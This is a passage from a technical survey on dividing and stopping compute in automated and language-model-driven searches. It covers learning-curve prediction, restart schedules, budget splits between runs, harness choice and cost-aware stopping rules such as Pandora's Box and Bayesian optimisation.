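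Let ŷ be the predicted final score, σ the typical error of the prediction and y_best the score of the incumbent. The search stops a candidate when

Φ((y_best − ŷ) / σ) ≥ Δ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is how sure the search must be that the candidate will not win. With an incumbent at 92% accuracy, a typical error of one point and Δ = 0.99, a candidate predicted to reach 89% stops, because the left side is 0.999. One predicted to reach 90% continues at 0.977, although it would stop if Δ were 0.95.

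In a full architecture search with Δ = 0.99, this rule made the search 3.8 times as fast and produced networks about as accurate as the original search did. The original search used 100 GPU-days, so the rule would save roughly 74. In a simulation with deeper networks, only the strict setting of 0.99 consistently kept the best candidate. Baker and colleagues also added prediction to Hyperband, which then tried the same number of candidates in half the computing time.

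The 100 complete curves take a large, fixed amount of compute. That makes sense in a search with thousands of candidates, but it would take up most of the compute in a search with 143. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tested prediction within successive halving on models of advertising-style click data, hoping to rescue candidates that start slowly. Prediction performed competitively, but giving the extra compute to ordinary successive halving worked at least as well. They suggest that complete curves from earlier searches could change that.

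### Learning curves that cross

Every method that stops candidates on their current scores assumes that those ahead now will mostly be ahead at the end. This assumption fails when learning curves cross. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports a medical image dataset on which the network DenseNet121 scores significantly higher than MobileNetV2 with 24 training examples but significantly lower with 240. A search that made its first cut at 24 examples would probably drop MobileNetV2, the better network at 240.

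Two candidates' loss curves can cross even when neither looks unusual. Suppose that after t units of training, candidate A has a loss of 0.20 + 1/t and candidate B has a loss of 0.10 + 4/t. Both improve steadily with diminishing returns. B is much better in the end, but A has the lower loss until the curves cross at 30 units.

| Units of training | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 4.10 |
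| 9 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 27 | 0.237 | 0.248 |
| 81 | 0.212 | 0.149 |

In the bracket of 81 candidates, the cuts come at 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, and A is ahead of B each time. Hyperband does little to keep B from being cut, since every bracket except the last makes a cut at 27 units or earlier, and the last bracket has only 5 of the 143 candidates.

Slow starters like B are common. A run with a low learning rate often improves slowly at first but can still end with a lower loss. Many training schedules also cut the learning rate sharply partway through, which can cause a sudden jump in accuracy with no sign of it in the curve beforehand. In an open-ended search, dropping a slow starter may also discard a new kind of solution.

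Some learning curves are irregular in themselves. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error of standard learning methods changes with the amount of training data on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves got worse at some point or failed to show diminishing returns. This figure counts only statistically clear irregularities, so the true share may be higher. On some curves the error rises to a peak and then falls again, so stopping at the peak can remove a good candidate. On others the error falls at first and then rises without recovering, which lets a bad candidate through.

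Irregular curves were much more common for some methods than others. They made up 1.5% of the curves for decision trees, 28% for simple neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Yan and colleagues also ran successive halving on their data and found that crossing curves made it harder to choose the right method. A search that compares very different kinds of candidate should therefore make its first cut later than one that only varies a learning rate.

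### How well early rank predicts final rank

On a benchmark of image networks trained for up to 200 epochs, Wang and colleagues found that about 70% of the designs in the bottom half at epoch 10 were still there at the end. They take this as evidence that early stopping is safe, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because 50% would stay there by chance if early scores were unrelated to final ones. If a search dropped the bottom half at epoch 10, about 30% of the dropped designs would have finished in the top half. Many of these would probably have finished near the middle, where a small change in score moves a design from one half to the other, so losing them does little harm. The rank correlation between early and final accuracy reached 0.6 after a few epochs and then rose steadily.

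Even when early and final rankings correlate highly across all candidates, an early cut can remove the eventual winner. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies the tuning of DPO, a method that trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. About 20% of the way through training, the leading settings were also the eventual best for models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but not for a model with 1 billion. For the 1-billion model, the eventual best settings first took the lead about 70% of the way through, and the lead changed again at the last checkpoint before the end. Yet that model's overall ranking settled early, while the 8-billion model's was the least stable. The useful measurement for early stopping is therefore how often the eventual winner survives each cut.

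The final result of an entire search run also becomes easier to predict as the run progresses. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) reports rank correlations with the final result of between 0 and 0.47 after a tenth of the steps, and above 0.70 in 11 of 12 cases at the halfway point.

The crudest form of early stopping stops training every candidate at the same early epoch. RANK-NOSH instead sorts candidates into levels, as successive halving does, but it pauses weak candidates rather than discarding them, and can resume them later if they compare well with newer ones. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a set of small images in 100 categories, measuring the budget in total training epochs. The best design in the benchmark has a validation accuracy of 73.49%.

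| Method | 20,000 epochs (full training) | 5,550 epochs | 2,969 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| arch2vec-BO, an earlier search method, with one early epoch for all | 73.29% | 73.23% | 71.88% |
| RANK-NOSH's predictor, with one early epoch for all | 73.49% | not given | 72.46% |
| RANK-NOSH | not applicable | 73.49% | 73.44% |

At 5,550 epochs, stopping every candidate early barely lowers the older method's accuracy. At 2,969 epochs, when each of its 100 candidates gets about 30 epochs, its accuracy drops to nearly the 71.36% that random search achieves with full training. RANK-NOSH stays accurate at the same budget because it still trains its most promising candidates to the end. Much of its advantage seems to come from the levels, since the method in the middle row uses the same predictor without them.

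RANK-NOSH's predictor learns from pairs of candidates and treats whichever has been trained longer as the better one. If the search pauses a slow starter by mistake, the predictor learns to rank that design low and may steer later proposals away from similar ones.

Further tests on the same images compared two ways of saving more compute. Shortening the early levels, so that the first cut came at epoch 5 instead of 10, reduced the budget from 5,550 to 3,400 epochs, and accuracy fell only to 73.42%. Keeping 30% of the candidates at each level instead of half reduced the budget to 2,950 epochs, but accuracy fell to 72.80%. On this benchmark at least, when the budget is short, training candidates for less time before each cut works better than dropping more of them at each cut.

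## Dividing a budget between many runs and long runs

Successive halving divides a budget among candidates that do not depend on one another. In a search that evolves programs, each candidate builds on earlier ones, so somebody also has to decide how many separate runs to start and how long each should continue. With a budget of B trials, a search can start k runs of t trials each as long as

k × t ≤ B.

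A budget of 800 trials allows one run of 800 trials, four runs of 200 or 40 runs of 20. Making the runs longer leaves more time in each to refine a good idea but gives fewer chances of finding one.

### The expected best of several runs

A search with several runs keeps only the best result, so the value of a split is the expected best score over its k runs. Logs of earlier runs are enough to estimate it. Suppose n runs have each completed t trials, and let M₁ to Mₙ be their best scores, sorted from lowest to highest. The average best score over all possible groups of k runs is

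E = Σ Mᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weight on each score is the share of groups in which that run is the best.

If four runs end with scores of 50, 60, 70 and 90, a single run scores 67.5 on average, the best of two scores 78.3 on average, and the best of all four scores 90. If the same runs had scored 45, 55, 65 and 80 halfway through, the best of four half-length runs would score 80. Four half-length runs use as many trials as two full-length runs, so the shorter runs are slightly better at that budget (80 against an average of 78.3).

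Extra runs help only if their results vary, since a second run adds almost nothing when all runs end at about the same score. A search may need many runs when success is rare. If each run succeeds with probability p, at least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. FunSearch found its record cap set in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, a search needs about 24 runs for a 50% chance of success and 80 for a 90% chance.

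### When restarting pays

Restarting means abandoning a run and beginning again from scratch. Let X be the number of trials a run needs to reach some target, and suppose every run that has not succeeded restarts after L trials. The expected number of trials until success is then

E[min(X, L)] / P(X ≤ L).

Suppose half of all runs reach the target at trial 10 and the other half at trial 1,000. Without restarts, the search needs 505 trials on average. Restarting after trial 10 reduces this to 10 / 0.5 = 20, because the search never continues an unlucky run to trial 1,000. Solvers for scheduling and logic problems often restart because a few of their runs take far longer than the rest.

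Restarts do harm when all runs need roughly the same time. If every run succeeds somewhere between trial 60 and trial 100, restarting every 50 trials guarantees failure. Restarting makes no difference when the chance of success is the same at every trial, however long the search has been running. So restarts help when a run becomes less likely to succeed soon the longer it goes without success.

The best value of L depends on the distribution of X, which nobody knows at the start of a new problem. In 1993, Michael Luby and colleagues published a sequence of run lengths that does not require this knowledge:

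1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds a run twice as long as the longest one. The 15 runs above consist of eight runs of one trial, four of two, two of four and one of eight. That is eight trials at each length and 32 in total. Whatever the best length is, a fair share of the budget goes to runs of about that length. The rest goes to other lengths because the best one is unknown, and this overhead grows only with the number of different lengths, which increases with the logarithm of the longest.

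If restarting at the best fixed cutoff takes ℓ trials on average, Luby's schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. No schedule that works for every distribution can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes independent runs and a definite target. An open-ended search has no such target, although its users can choose a score that would satisfy them.

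### Restarts in searches that use language models

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, tested Luby's schedule on a search for programs that control hot steel rolling. In each trial, a language model proposed a strategy, wrote it as code and received detailed feedback from a simulator. The researchers had logs of 52 independent runs with 730 trials in total.

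Over a whole budget, runs of 10 to 20 trials did about as well as the best mixture of lengths the researchers could find in hindsight. Single-trial runs fell clearly behind as the budget grew, and runs of 30 trials also did worse. Two other results might suggest restarting after about four trials. Half of the runs found their best program by trial 4, and a comparison of the next trial's expected gain also favored restarting at about that point. But that comparison covers only one trial ahead, so it ignores improvements that build on each other.

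They then estimated how many trials each schedule would need to reach a given reward.

| Target reward | Best fixed cutoff, known in hindsight | Restart every 30 trials | Luby, unit of 1 trial | Luby, unit of 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 20.2 | 33.7 | 45.1 | 36.2 |
| 50 | 76.0 | 140.0 | 214.1 | 110.8 |

With a unit of five, Luby's schedule uses run lengths of 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10, 20 and so on. Across the five targets in the study, this schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many trials as the best cutoff. With a unit of one, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because too much of the budget went to runs that were too short to achieve anything. Somebody using the schedule therefore still has to judge what the shortest run worth starting is.

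A real campaign of 160 trials with the five-trial unit reached a reward of 51.6, compared with 55.5 for the best of the original 730 trials. In 14 of its 15 runs, the best program came after the first. In the other run, the first program scored 50.0, a good result without any refinement.

A restart can reuse some earlier results. Siboni and colleagues ran a second campaign in which later runs could see the top three programs so far. The median run improved from 34.4 to 43.2, but the best result fell from 51.6 to 48.3. There was only one campaign of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance. Shared examples may also have made the runs more alike, which would reduce the benefit of taking the best of several.

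Restarts may work better when they pass on less information. *LLM4LLM* (2026) describes a search for fast GPU code in which a restart keeps a compact list of constraints but lets the model reconsider which operations to optimise. In one example with a budget of 15 candidates, the search without restarts kept returning to the same narrow kind of solution and ended with code that ran in 8.01 milliseconds. With restarts, it combined more of the computation into one step and reached 1.42 milliseconds. This is a single illustrative example, so it doesn't show how often restarts help.

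### When continuing is better

The largest test of restarts, which studied coding agents, produced evidence against restarting. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts to fix software issues to see whether a monitor could spot a failing attempt early enough to make a restart worthwhile. Under a cap of 75,000 tokens, for example, a restart after 20,000 leaves 55,000 for the new attempt, which has to read the code again.

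Uninterrupted attempts solved more issues with fewer tokens on average than either random or monitor-guided restarts in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold. At 20,000 tokens, given one successful and one failed attempt at the same issue, the monitors picked the successful one about 50% of the time, no better than chance. This was true both of monitors that simply counted the agent's actions and of a small language model trained for the purpose.

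Restarts guided by a monitor solved up to 1.98 percentage points more issues than random restarts. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting attempts at easy issues. Choosing which attempts at the same issue to stop changed the result by between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

The results fit the theory of restarts. Attempts at the same issue mostly had the same outcome, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82, so a new attempt at a hard issue would usually fail too. The agents' early work also had no score, and by 20,000 tokens they had edited code in only about a third of the attempts in the main dataset. An evolutionary search, by contrast, scores a complete candidate at every trial, which gives a much better basis for deciding whether to continue.

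Much of the loss comes from discarding work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system that could carry code edits over from a stopped attempt to its replacement. Carrying over the edits raised the share of solved issues from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

### Forty runs of two hundred trials

Most published comparisons of evolutionary searches use a single split of the budget. The IBM study by Oved and colleagues used its 40 runs of 200 trials to measure a grid of splits on five tasks. It tested EvoX, OpenEvolve (an open version of AlphaEvolve) and AdaEvolve. The researchers logged every score, so they could calculate the expected best score for any smaller split without running it separately.

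With about 800 trials, a tenth of the full budget, the best splits on the three computer-systems tasks were as follows.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling the serving of language models | 4 runs × 196 trials | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

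The contrast is sharpest in the top row, where EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. But going from one full-length run to 40 raised EvoX's expected score on that task only from 26.254 to 26.256, and OpenEvolve's from 26.240 to 26.256, so the wrong split would probably barely lower either score. AdaEvolve's score rose more, from 26.285 to 26.788.

The ranking of the strategies also depended on the number of runs. The next table gives expected best scores at full length, where higher is better. The Heilbronn problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible.

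| Task | Runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud transfers (thousandths) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Cloud transfers (thousandths) | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn problem (hundredths) | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | 3.039 |
| Heilbronn problem (hundredths) | 40 | 3.523 | 3.388 | 3.498 |

EvoX was the worst strategy for cloud transfers with one run and the best with 40. A team that can do only one run should therefore not choose a strategy by its best result over many. The strategies' ranking also changed on the transaction task, but a flaw in that task's evaluator inflated some scores.

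The figures for 40 runs are less reliable than those for one. Only one group of 40 can be drawn from 40 runs, so the "expected" best is the best run that occurred. Each ranking in those rows depends on the single best run from each strategy, and another set of 40 might well reverse a gap as small as 3.523 against 3.498. For the same reason, the best length at the full budget partly reflects when one lucky run peaked. The splits at a tenth of the budget are more reliable because they average over many possible groups.

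The researchers also checked how often a partial budget gave a different order from the full one. Adding runs steadily corrected the order, but lengthening them corrected it only late. On every task, the order became reliable only after a large part of the budget was used.

### Breadth within a run

A single run can also be broad or deep. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple search with T generations. In each generation, a language model writes N variations of the best program so far, and the search keeps the best. This takes C = T × N model calls. For a given C, the search can range from T = 1, where every call writes a variation of the starting program, to N = 1, where each call builds on the best result so far.

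On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, many splits gave almost the same result. On a problem about spreading out 16 points evenly, the best results came from a balanced split. The researchers described both patterns with one formula, in which V is the score and 1 is the best published result:

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N.

The coefficient c measures how much generations and variations reinforce each other. The best split can lie at an extreme when c is near zero, but is balanced when c is clearly negative. For Qwen3-8B on the points problem, a is −0.208, b is −0.290 and c is −0.106. With these values, the best split of 512 calls is roughly 15 generations of 33 variations.

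The advantage of using several generations can be small. With 128 calls, the best split for that model beat a single generation by 0.10 on the points problem and by 0.12 on circle packing. With 512 calls, the lead on the points problem shrank to 0.016.

Xing and colleagues suggest that the best split depends on how often the model happens to pick the right kind of algorithm. If it rarely does, more variations make it more likely that at least one starts from the right idea, but if it usually does, the calls are better used for refinement.

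Even with the same split, some runs stalled at low scores. The researchers therefore started ten runs in parallel and used a bandit algorithm to decide which run received each further call. This kind of algorithm balances trying uncertain options against using the best one so far. Across eight combinations of model and problem, this approach raised the average score by 12.3% over the strongest of three existing evolutionary systems.

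That figure uses whichever of three bandit rules scored best on each combination, which nobody could know beforehand. A stricter comparison, based on the published scores, uses only one rule, Thompson sampling. It averaged 0.886, against 0.844 for giving the ten runs equal turns and 0.817 for putting every call into one run. Having ten runs therefore accounts for over a third of the gain over a single run. Thompson sampling's entire lead over equal turns comes from the two combinations that involve the Heilbronn problem, where results varied most from run to run. On the other combinations, it was slightly worse than equal turns on average.

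Five, 10 or 20 parallel runs often worked best, while 50 tended to leave each run too few calls to get far.

### Choosing a harness during the search

The best split also depends on the harness, the program that chooses which earlier candidates to build on. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* compares 30 harnesses on 12 pairs of model and problem, using 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline harness always builds on the best candidate so far. The others add features such as a pool of good candidates, occasional returns to weaker ones, tree search or several populations that evolve in parallel. Within each pair, every harness got five runs, all with the same budget.

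No fixed harness was significantly better than the baseline across the 12 pairs. The strongest one built on the incumbent 80% of the time and otherwise on a randomly chosen earlier candidate. Its p-value was 0.023 on its own, but the best of 30 harnesses will often look good by luck, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.678. The full OpenEvolve design came last. Moving the budget from many variations per step to more steps did not consistently help either.

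Someone facing a new problem could therefore try several harnesses and drop the weak ones partway. This works only if early scores predict final ones. In this study, they predicted poorly after a tenth of a run but well by the halfway point. Some of that improvement in prediction is automatic because a run's best score can never fall, so a run that finds nothing better after the halfway point ends with its halfway score.

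To compare schedules fairly, the researchers gave each one a budget equal to five full runs. If m runs reach a checkpoint at fraction q of a full run and s of them continue to the end, the cost is

m × q + s × (1 − q).

Taking 17 runs to the 25% mark and completing one uses the compute of 17 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 5 full runs. Taking nine runs to the halfway mark and completing one uses the same amount. A schedule can also drop runs in stages. Starting 12 runs and keeping five after the first quarter, two after the second and one after the third uses (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × 0.25 = 5 full runs.

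The researchers simulated each schedule 100,000 times for each pair by drawing from their recorded runs.

| Use of five full runs' budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen harness, five runs | 82.49% |
| Baseline harness, five runs | 84.35% |
| Five different harnesses, one run each | 84.54% |
| 17 runs to the 25% mark, one completed | 84.87% |
| Nine runs to the 50% mark, one completed | 85.09% |
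| 12, then 5, then 2, then 1 | 85.75% |

The best schedule beat five runs of the baseline by 1.4 percentage points and five different harnesses by 1.2. These gains are small, and the schedule was the best of 20 that the researchers tried. Almost 90% of the total improvement over the baseline came from the Heilbronn problem. With the smallest model, the score on that problem rose from 24.50% to 35.07%, but with Qwen3-4B it fell from 56.05% to 52.42%. On the other two problems, every score changed by less than one point.

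Stopping too many runs early can give worse results than stopping none. When all the harnesses used the same type of tree search, five full runs of different harnesses averaged 84.87%. Starting 17 runs and completing only one averaged 83.80%, which was also below the baseline's 84.36%. Most of the drop again came from Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem, where the score fell from 56.97% to 37.85%. The leading runs at the 25% mark evidently often did not turn out to be the best. A gentler schedule, which started eight runs and kept six, five and then one, averaged 85.47%.

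### Widening a tree as it grows

A tree search can choose between breadth and depth at every node, so it does not need one split for the whole budget. Each node is a candidate, and its children are candidates that build on it. When a language model writes the candidates, a node can have any number of children, so a search that always added another child to the same node would never go deep.

Progressive widening limits the number of children by how often the search has visited the node. It allows a new child only while

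number of children < w × N^α,

where N is the number of visits, and w and α are constants. With w = 1 and α = 0.5, a node can have 4 children after 16 visits, 10 after 100 and 20 after 400. Since 100 visits shared among 10 children come to about 10 each, the search goes deeper as it becomes broader. A higher α favours breadth, and α = 0.8 would allow 40 children after 100 visits. With α = 0, the number of children stays fixed however long the search runs.

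Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, used this rule in a system that chooses its own hypotheses to test on a dataset. A hypothesis counts as surprising if the test moves the language model from believing it to doubting it, or the reverse. When a node has its full number of children, the system moves to the child with the highest value of

average surprise below the child + C × √(2 log N_parent / N_child)

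and applies the same rule there. The second term favours children that the search has rarely visited, and the constant C sets its weight.

With a budget of 500 hypotheses, the system found 5% to 29% more surprising results than the other search methods and did best on 17 of 21 datasets. One of the other methods, beam search, generated 64 candidates per level and kept eight. Since 500 hypotheses cover fewer than eight such levels, beam search used its budget on breadth whether or not breadth was useful. The system's rate of finding new surprises also fell much less over time than the other methods' rates did, so a larger budget would probably have kept producing them.

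The greedy baseline was the same tree search with C set to zero, so the advantage over it comes from exploring neglected branches. The comparison does not isolate the effect of progressive widening. The researchers also compared the methods on the same measure of surprise that the system optimised, although human experts were also surprised by about two thirds of the findings that the system labelled surprising.

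### Whether the best split can be known in advance

Nobody can yet predict the best split for a new problem. Oved and colleagues say it is an open question how to predict the split without first exploring the grid of runs and trials, which took 8,000 trials for each strategy and task. Xing and colleagues describe their formula as a summary of the data rather than a law, and have not shown that it carries over to new tasks. The formula does not carry over between models either. On the points problem, c is −0.106 for the 8-billion-parameter model but +0.024 for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model shows no sign that a balanced split is best.

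Part of the budget can go towards pilot runs that help choose the split. Ten pilot runs of 40 trials each are enough to estimate the result of any split with at most ten runs and at most 40 trials per run. They don't show how runs would perform beyond 40 trials, and the estimates for splits with eight or nine runs depend heavily on the one or two best pilot results.

If the search saves the state of its pilot runs, it can continue the best ones. With a budget of 800 trials, ten runs of 40 use half of it, and the other 400 trials can extend the best four runs by 100 each. Keeping four gives a run that starts slowly some chance to catch up, and a search with very uneven progress might keep six. If the best runs have all stopped improving by trial 40, fresh runs are probably a better use of the remaining trials.

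## Deciding when the whole search should stop

The whole search should end once neither a longer run nor a new one is worth the compute. Most searches end by one of three simple rules: after a fixed number of trials, after a set number of trials without improvement, or when the score reaches a target.

### Simple rules and how they go wrong

A fixed number of trials can be far too many or too few. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, measured how early searches could have stopped. On one standard test function with four variables, runs took an average of 8.5 of their 96 trials to come close enough to the optimum, so about 90% of the budget was unnecessary. When the same method tuned an image classifier, 12% of runs had not reached the required accuracy after all 64 trials.

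A patience rule stops the search after k trials in a row without improvement. Those last k trials always use compute without improving the result, and the rule stops the search too early if improvements are rarer than whoever chose k assumed. Karpathy's two days of autoresearch produced 20 improvements in 700 experiments, or one in 35. If each experiment had that same 1-in-35 chance of an improvement, a patience of 20 would end the search before the next improvement 56% of the time, and a patience of 100 would do so about 6% of the time.

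Improvements usually become rarer as the best result so far gets better. In a purely random search, trial n has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the chance that the next k trials bring no improvement is n / (n + k). With a patience of 20 trials, that chance is 50% after 20 trials and 83% after 100. To keep it at 50%, the patience has to equal the number of trials already run, which means a patience of 100 after 100 trials.

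Tiny improvements cause the opposite error, keeping the search running too long, because each one resets the count. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that stops when the gain over the last few trials is less than, for example, 1% of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all scores so far.

A target works well when somebody knows what score is possible, as with FunSearch's admissible set of 3,003 vectors. If the target is too low, the search ends while further gains would still take little compute. A search with too high a target never ends, so a team looking for a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with 22 multiplications could search forever if no such method exists.

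### Pandora's Box

None of these rules depends on the cost of a trial. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a problem that includes this cost. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes. She pays a known fee to open each box and see its prize, and she knows the probabilities of the possible prizes beforehand. She can stop at any time but keeps only the best prize she has found. An automated search is much the same problem when only its best candidate will be used.

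Each box has a reservation value g. This is the value of the incumbent at which opening the box would exactly break even:

E[max(v − g, 0)] = c,

where v is the uncertain prize and c is the cost. The left side is the expected excess over g. Pandora should open the box with the highest g first, and stop when her best prize beats the g of every box that is still closed. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better on average.

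If a box contains a prize R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation becomes p × (R − g) = c, so

g = R − c / p.

Suppose two boxes each cost 1 to open. One has a 10% chance of holding 50, so g = 50 − 10 = 40. The other has a 1% chance of holding 1,000, so g = 1,000 − 100 = 900. Someone who already holds 45 should leave the first box closed, because a 10% chance of gaining 5 is worth only 0.5, which is less than the cost of opening it. The second box is still worth opening, because a 1% chance of gaining 955 is worth 9.55.

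The best box to open first can be one with a lower immediate expected gain. In an example from *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), the searcher holds 10 and can open two boxes, losing 1 for each box opened. Box A has a 50% chance of 14, and box B has a 20% chance of 18. If the searcher could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected net gain of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, against 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 for B. But B has the higher reservation value, 13 against 12, and opening it first yields a higher average net payoff, 11.4 against 11.3. This is because a searcher who starts with A stops at 14 half the time, without trying for 18.

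A box's poor outcomes don't lower its reservation value, because the searcher can always fall back on the best option found so far. Weitzman therefore recommends early trials of options with a small chance of a large payoff. In his example, a company should start with the technology that costs more, takes longer and has the lower expected reward, although the expected value of doing so is only slightly higher, at 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with the other.

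When all the boxes are alike, the best strategy is to keep opening them until a prize exceeds their common reservation value. This is a target rule, but the cost and odds of a trial determine the target, which falls as trials become more expensive.

### Learning from failures

In Weitzman's problem, failures alone are never a reason to stop. Someone with an endless supply of boxes that each cost 1 to open and have a 1% chance of containing a prize of 1,000 should continue after 100 or even 1,000 failures, because the next box is worth as much as the first. Failures matter only when the searcher is unsure of the odds, as in almost every real search.

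A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this uncertainty. A Beta(a, b) belief about the chance of success has an average of a / (a + b), and each failure adds one to b. Suppose the prize is 1,000, a trial costs 1, and the belief at the start is Beta(1, 99), with an average of 1%. After n failures, the average is 1 / (100 + n), so the expected prize from the next trial is

1,000 / (100 + n).

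The expected gain from the next trial equals its cost after 900 failures, so the search should stop then. Looking one trial ahead is enough because every failure makes the next trial less promising. If the belief is right, the search finds the prize before stopping about 90% of the time and uses about 229 trials on average.

In general, the search should stop after aR/c − a − b failures. The next table applies this formula to other beliefs, with the same prize and cost.

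| Belief about the chance of success | Average | Failures before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 90 |
| Even odds that success is impossible; otherwise a 2% chance | 1% | 146 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 900 |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1% | 9,000 |
| Known to be exactly 1% | 1% | Never stop |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 990 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0 |

Five of these beliefs have the same average, but their stopping points range from 90 failures to no limit, because a failure changes some beliefs more than others. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), the chance of success is probably close to zero but might be large, so a few dozen failures are strong evidence that it is close to zero. Under Beta(10, 990), the chance is almost certainly near 1%, and 90 failures are not unusual. By contrast, the averages of Beta(1, 9) and Beta(1, 99) differ by a factor of ten, but their stopping points are only 90 trials apart.

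The table also shows that it can be rational to spend 9,000 searching for a prize of 1,000, because money already spent doesn't affect whether the next trial is worth its cost. If the Beta(10, 990) belief is right, such a long run of failures practically never happens. But if it is wrong, the search can lose nine times the value of the prize, which is a good reason to set a fixed budget as well.

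The calculation is harder when a search learns about several sources at once. Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that simple reservation values still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules.

### Stopping when no candidate is worth its cost

Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to predict a score for every untried candidate and give a standard deviation for each prediction. The predictions are more certain for candidates that resemble those already tried. After each trial, the search updates the model and uses it to choose the next candidate.

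Xie and colleagues adapted Pandora's Box to this kind of search. Their rule stops the search when

EI(x) ≤ λ × c(x) for every untried candidate x,

where EI(x) is the expected improvement over the incumbent, c(x) is the cost of trying x, and λ converts cost into units of score. This is equivalent to stopping when the incumbent beats every remaining reservation value, except that the reservation values now change after each trial.

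Suppose the incumbent has an error of 5.0%, and the model predicts 5.5% for another candidate, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The candidate will probably be worse, but it could be much better, and its expected improvement is about 0.20 points. If a user is willing to spend 10,000 seconds of training to reduce the error by one point, λ is 0.0001 points per second. The candidate is worth trying if it takes 1,000 seconds to train, which is equivalent to 0.1 points, but not if it takes 3,000 seconds, which is equivalent to 0.3.

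Xie and colleagues judge a search by the gap between its final score and the best possible one, plus its total cost. They proved that, by this measure, a search with this rule does no worse on average than one that stops right after its first trial. The guarantee requires the search to choose the candidate with either the best reservation value or the highest expected improvement per unit of cost. The search then runs a trial only if the expected improvement is at least as large as the cost, so the total expected improvement is at least as large as the total expected cost.

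This is a weak guarantee, because stopping at once is usually easy to beat. It also assumes that the model describes the problem correctly. Yet many of the other combinations of selection method and stopping rule in the experiments did worse than stopping at once, mostly because their rules allowed more trials regardless of the resources each one used.

The experiments used two benchmarks of networks that other researchers had already trained. One contains 2,000 settings for each of 35 datasets, and the other contains 32,768 network designs for each of three image datasets. The researchers combined four ways of choosing candidates with seven stopping rules and repeated each search 50 times. On the first benchmark, they treated a reduction in error of one percentage point as worth 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 seconds of training.

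On datasets with more than 10,000 examples, the new rule with either of its matching selection methods ranked among the top three combinations 70% to 90% of the time. Across all 35 datasets, it did so 60% to 74% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the new rule because the measure includes cost and the other rules largely leave it out.

The rule did poorly on many of the small datasets. It uses validation error to decide when to stop, but the researchers measured the final result by test error. On the 14 datasets where the rule did not rank among the best three stopping rules, only 36% of the top 20 settings by validation error were also in the top 20 by test error, compared with 84% on the other 21 datasets. Xie and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the benchmark, but a real search with a small validation set has the same problem. On two of the three image datasets, the rule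 also stopped noticeably late at one of the prices tested, probably because the model fitted those problems badly.

Simple rules remained competitive in some tests. When the search had to learn the costs as it went, a patience of five trials sometimes did slightly better than the new rule. No rule could stop the search during the first 20 trials, which removes the worst weakness of such a short patience. Xie and colleagues recommend this minimum because the model changes a lot early and can produce false signals to stop. For searches with many variables, they also average the signal over 20 trials.

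Another approach combines performance and cost in one number, the utility, and stops the search when utility has fallen far enough below its peak. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) measures the fall as a share of the estimated range of utility. If utility peaked at 0.80, is now 0.74 and has an estimated minimum of 0.50, it has fallen by 0.06 / 0.30 = 20% of the range. The threshold for stopping is higher when further improvement looks likely. A rule like this always runs some trials after the peak, because it can stop only after utility has fallen.

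### Fitting the rule to a fixed budget

Many users know their budget but couldn't say how many seconds of training a percentage point is worth. Xie and colleagues derive the conversion rate from the budget instead:

λ = U / (B − C),

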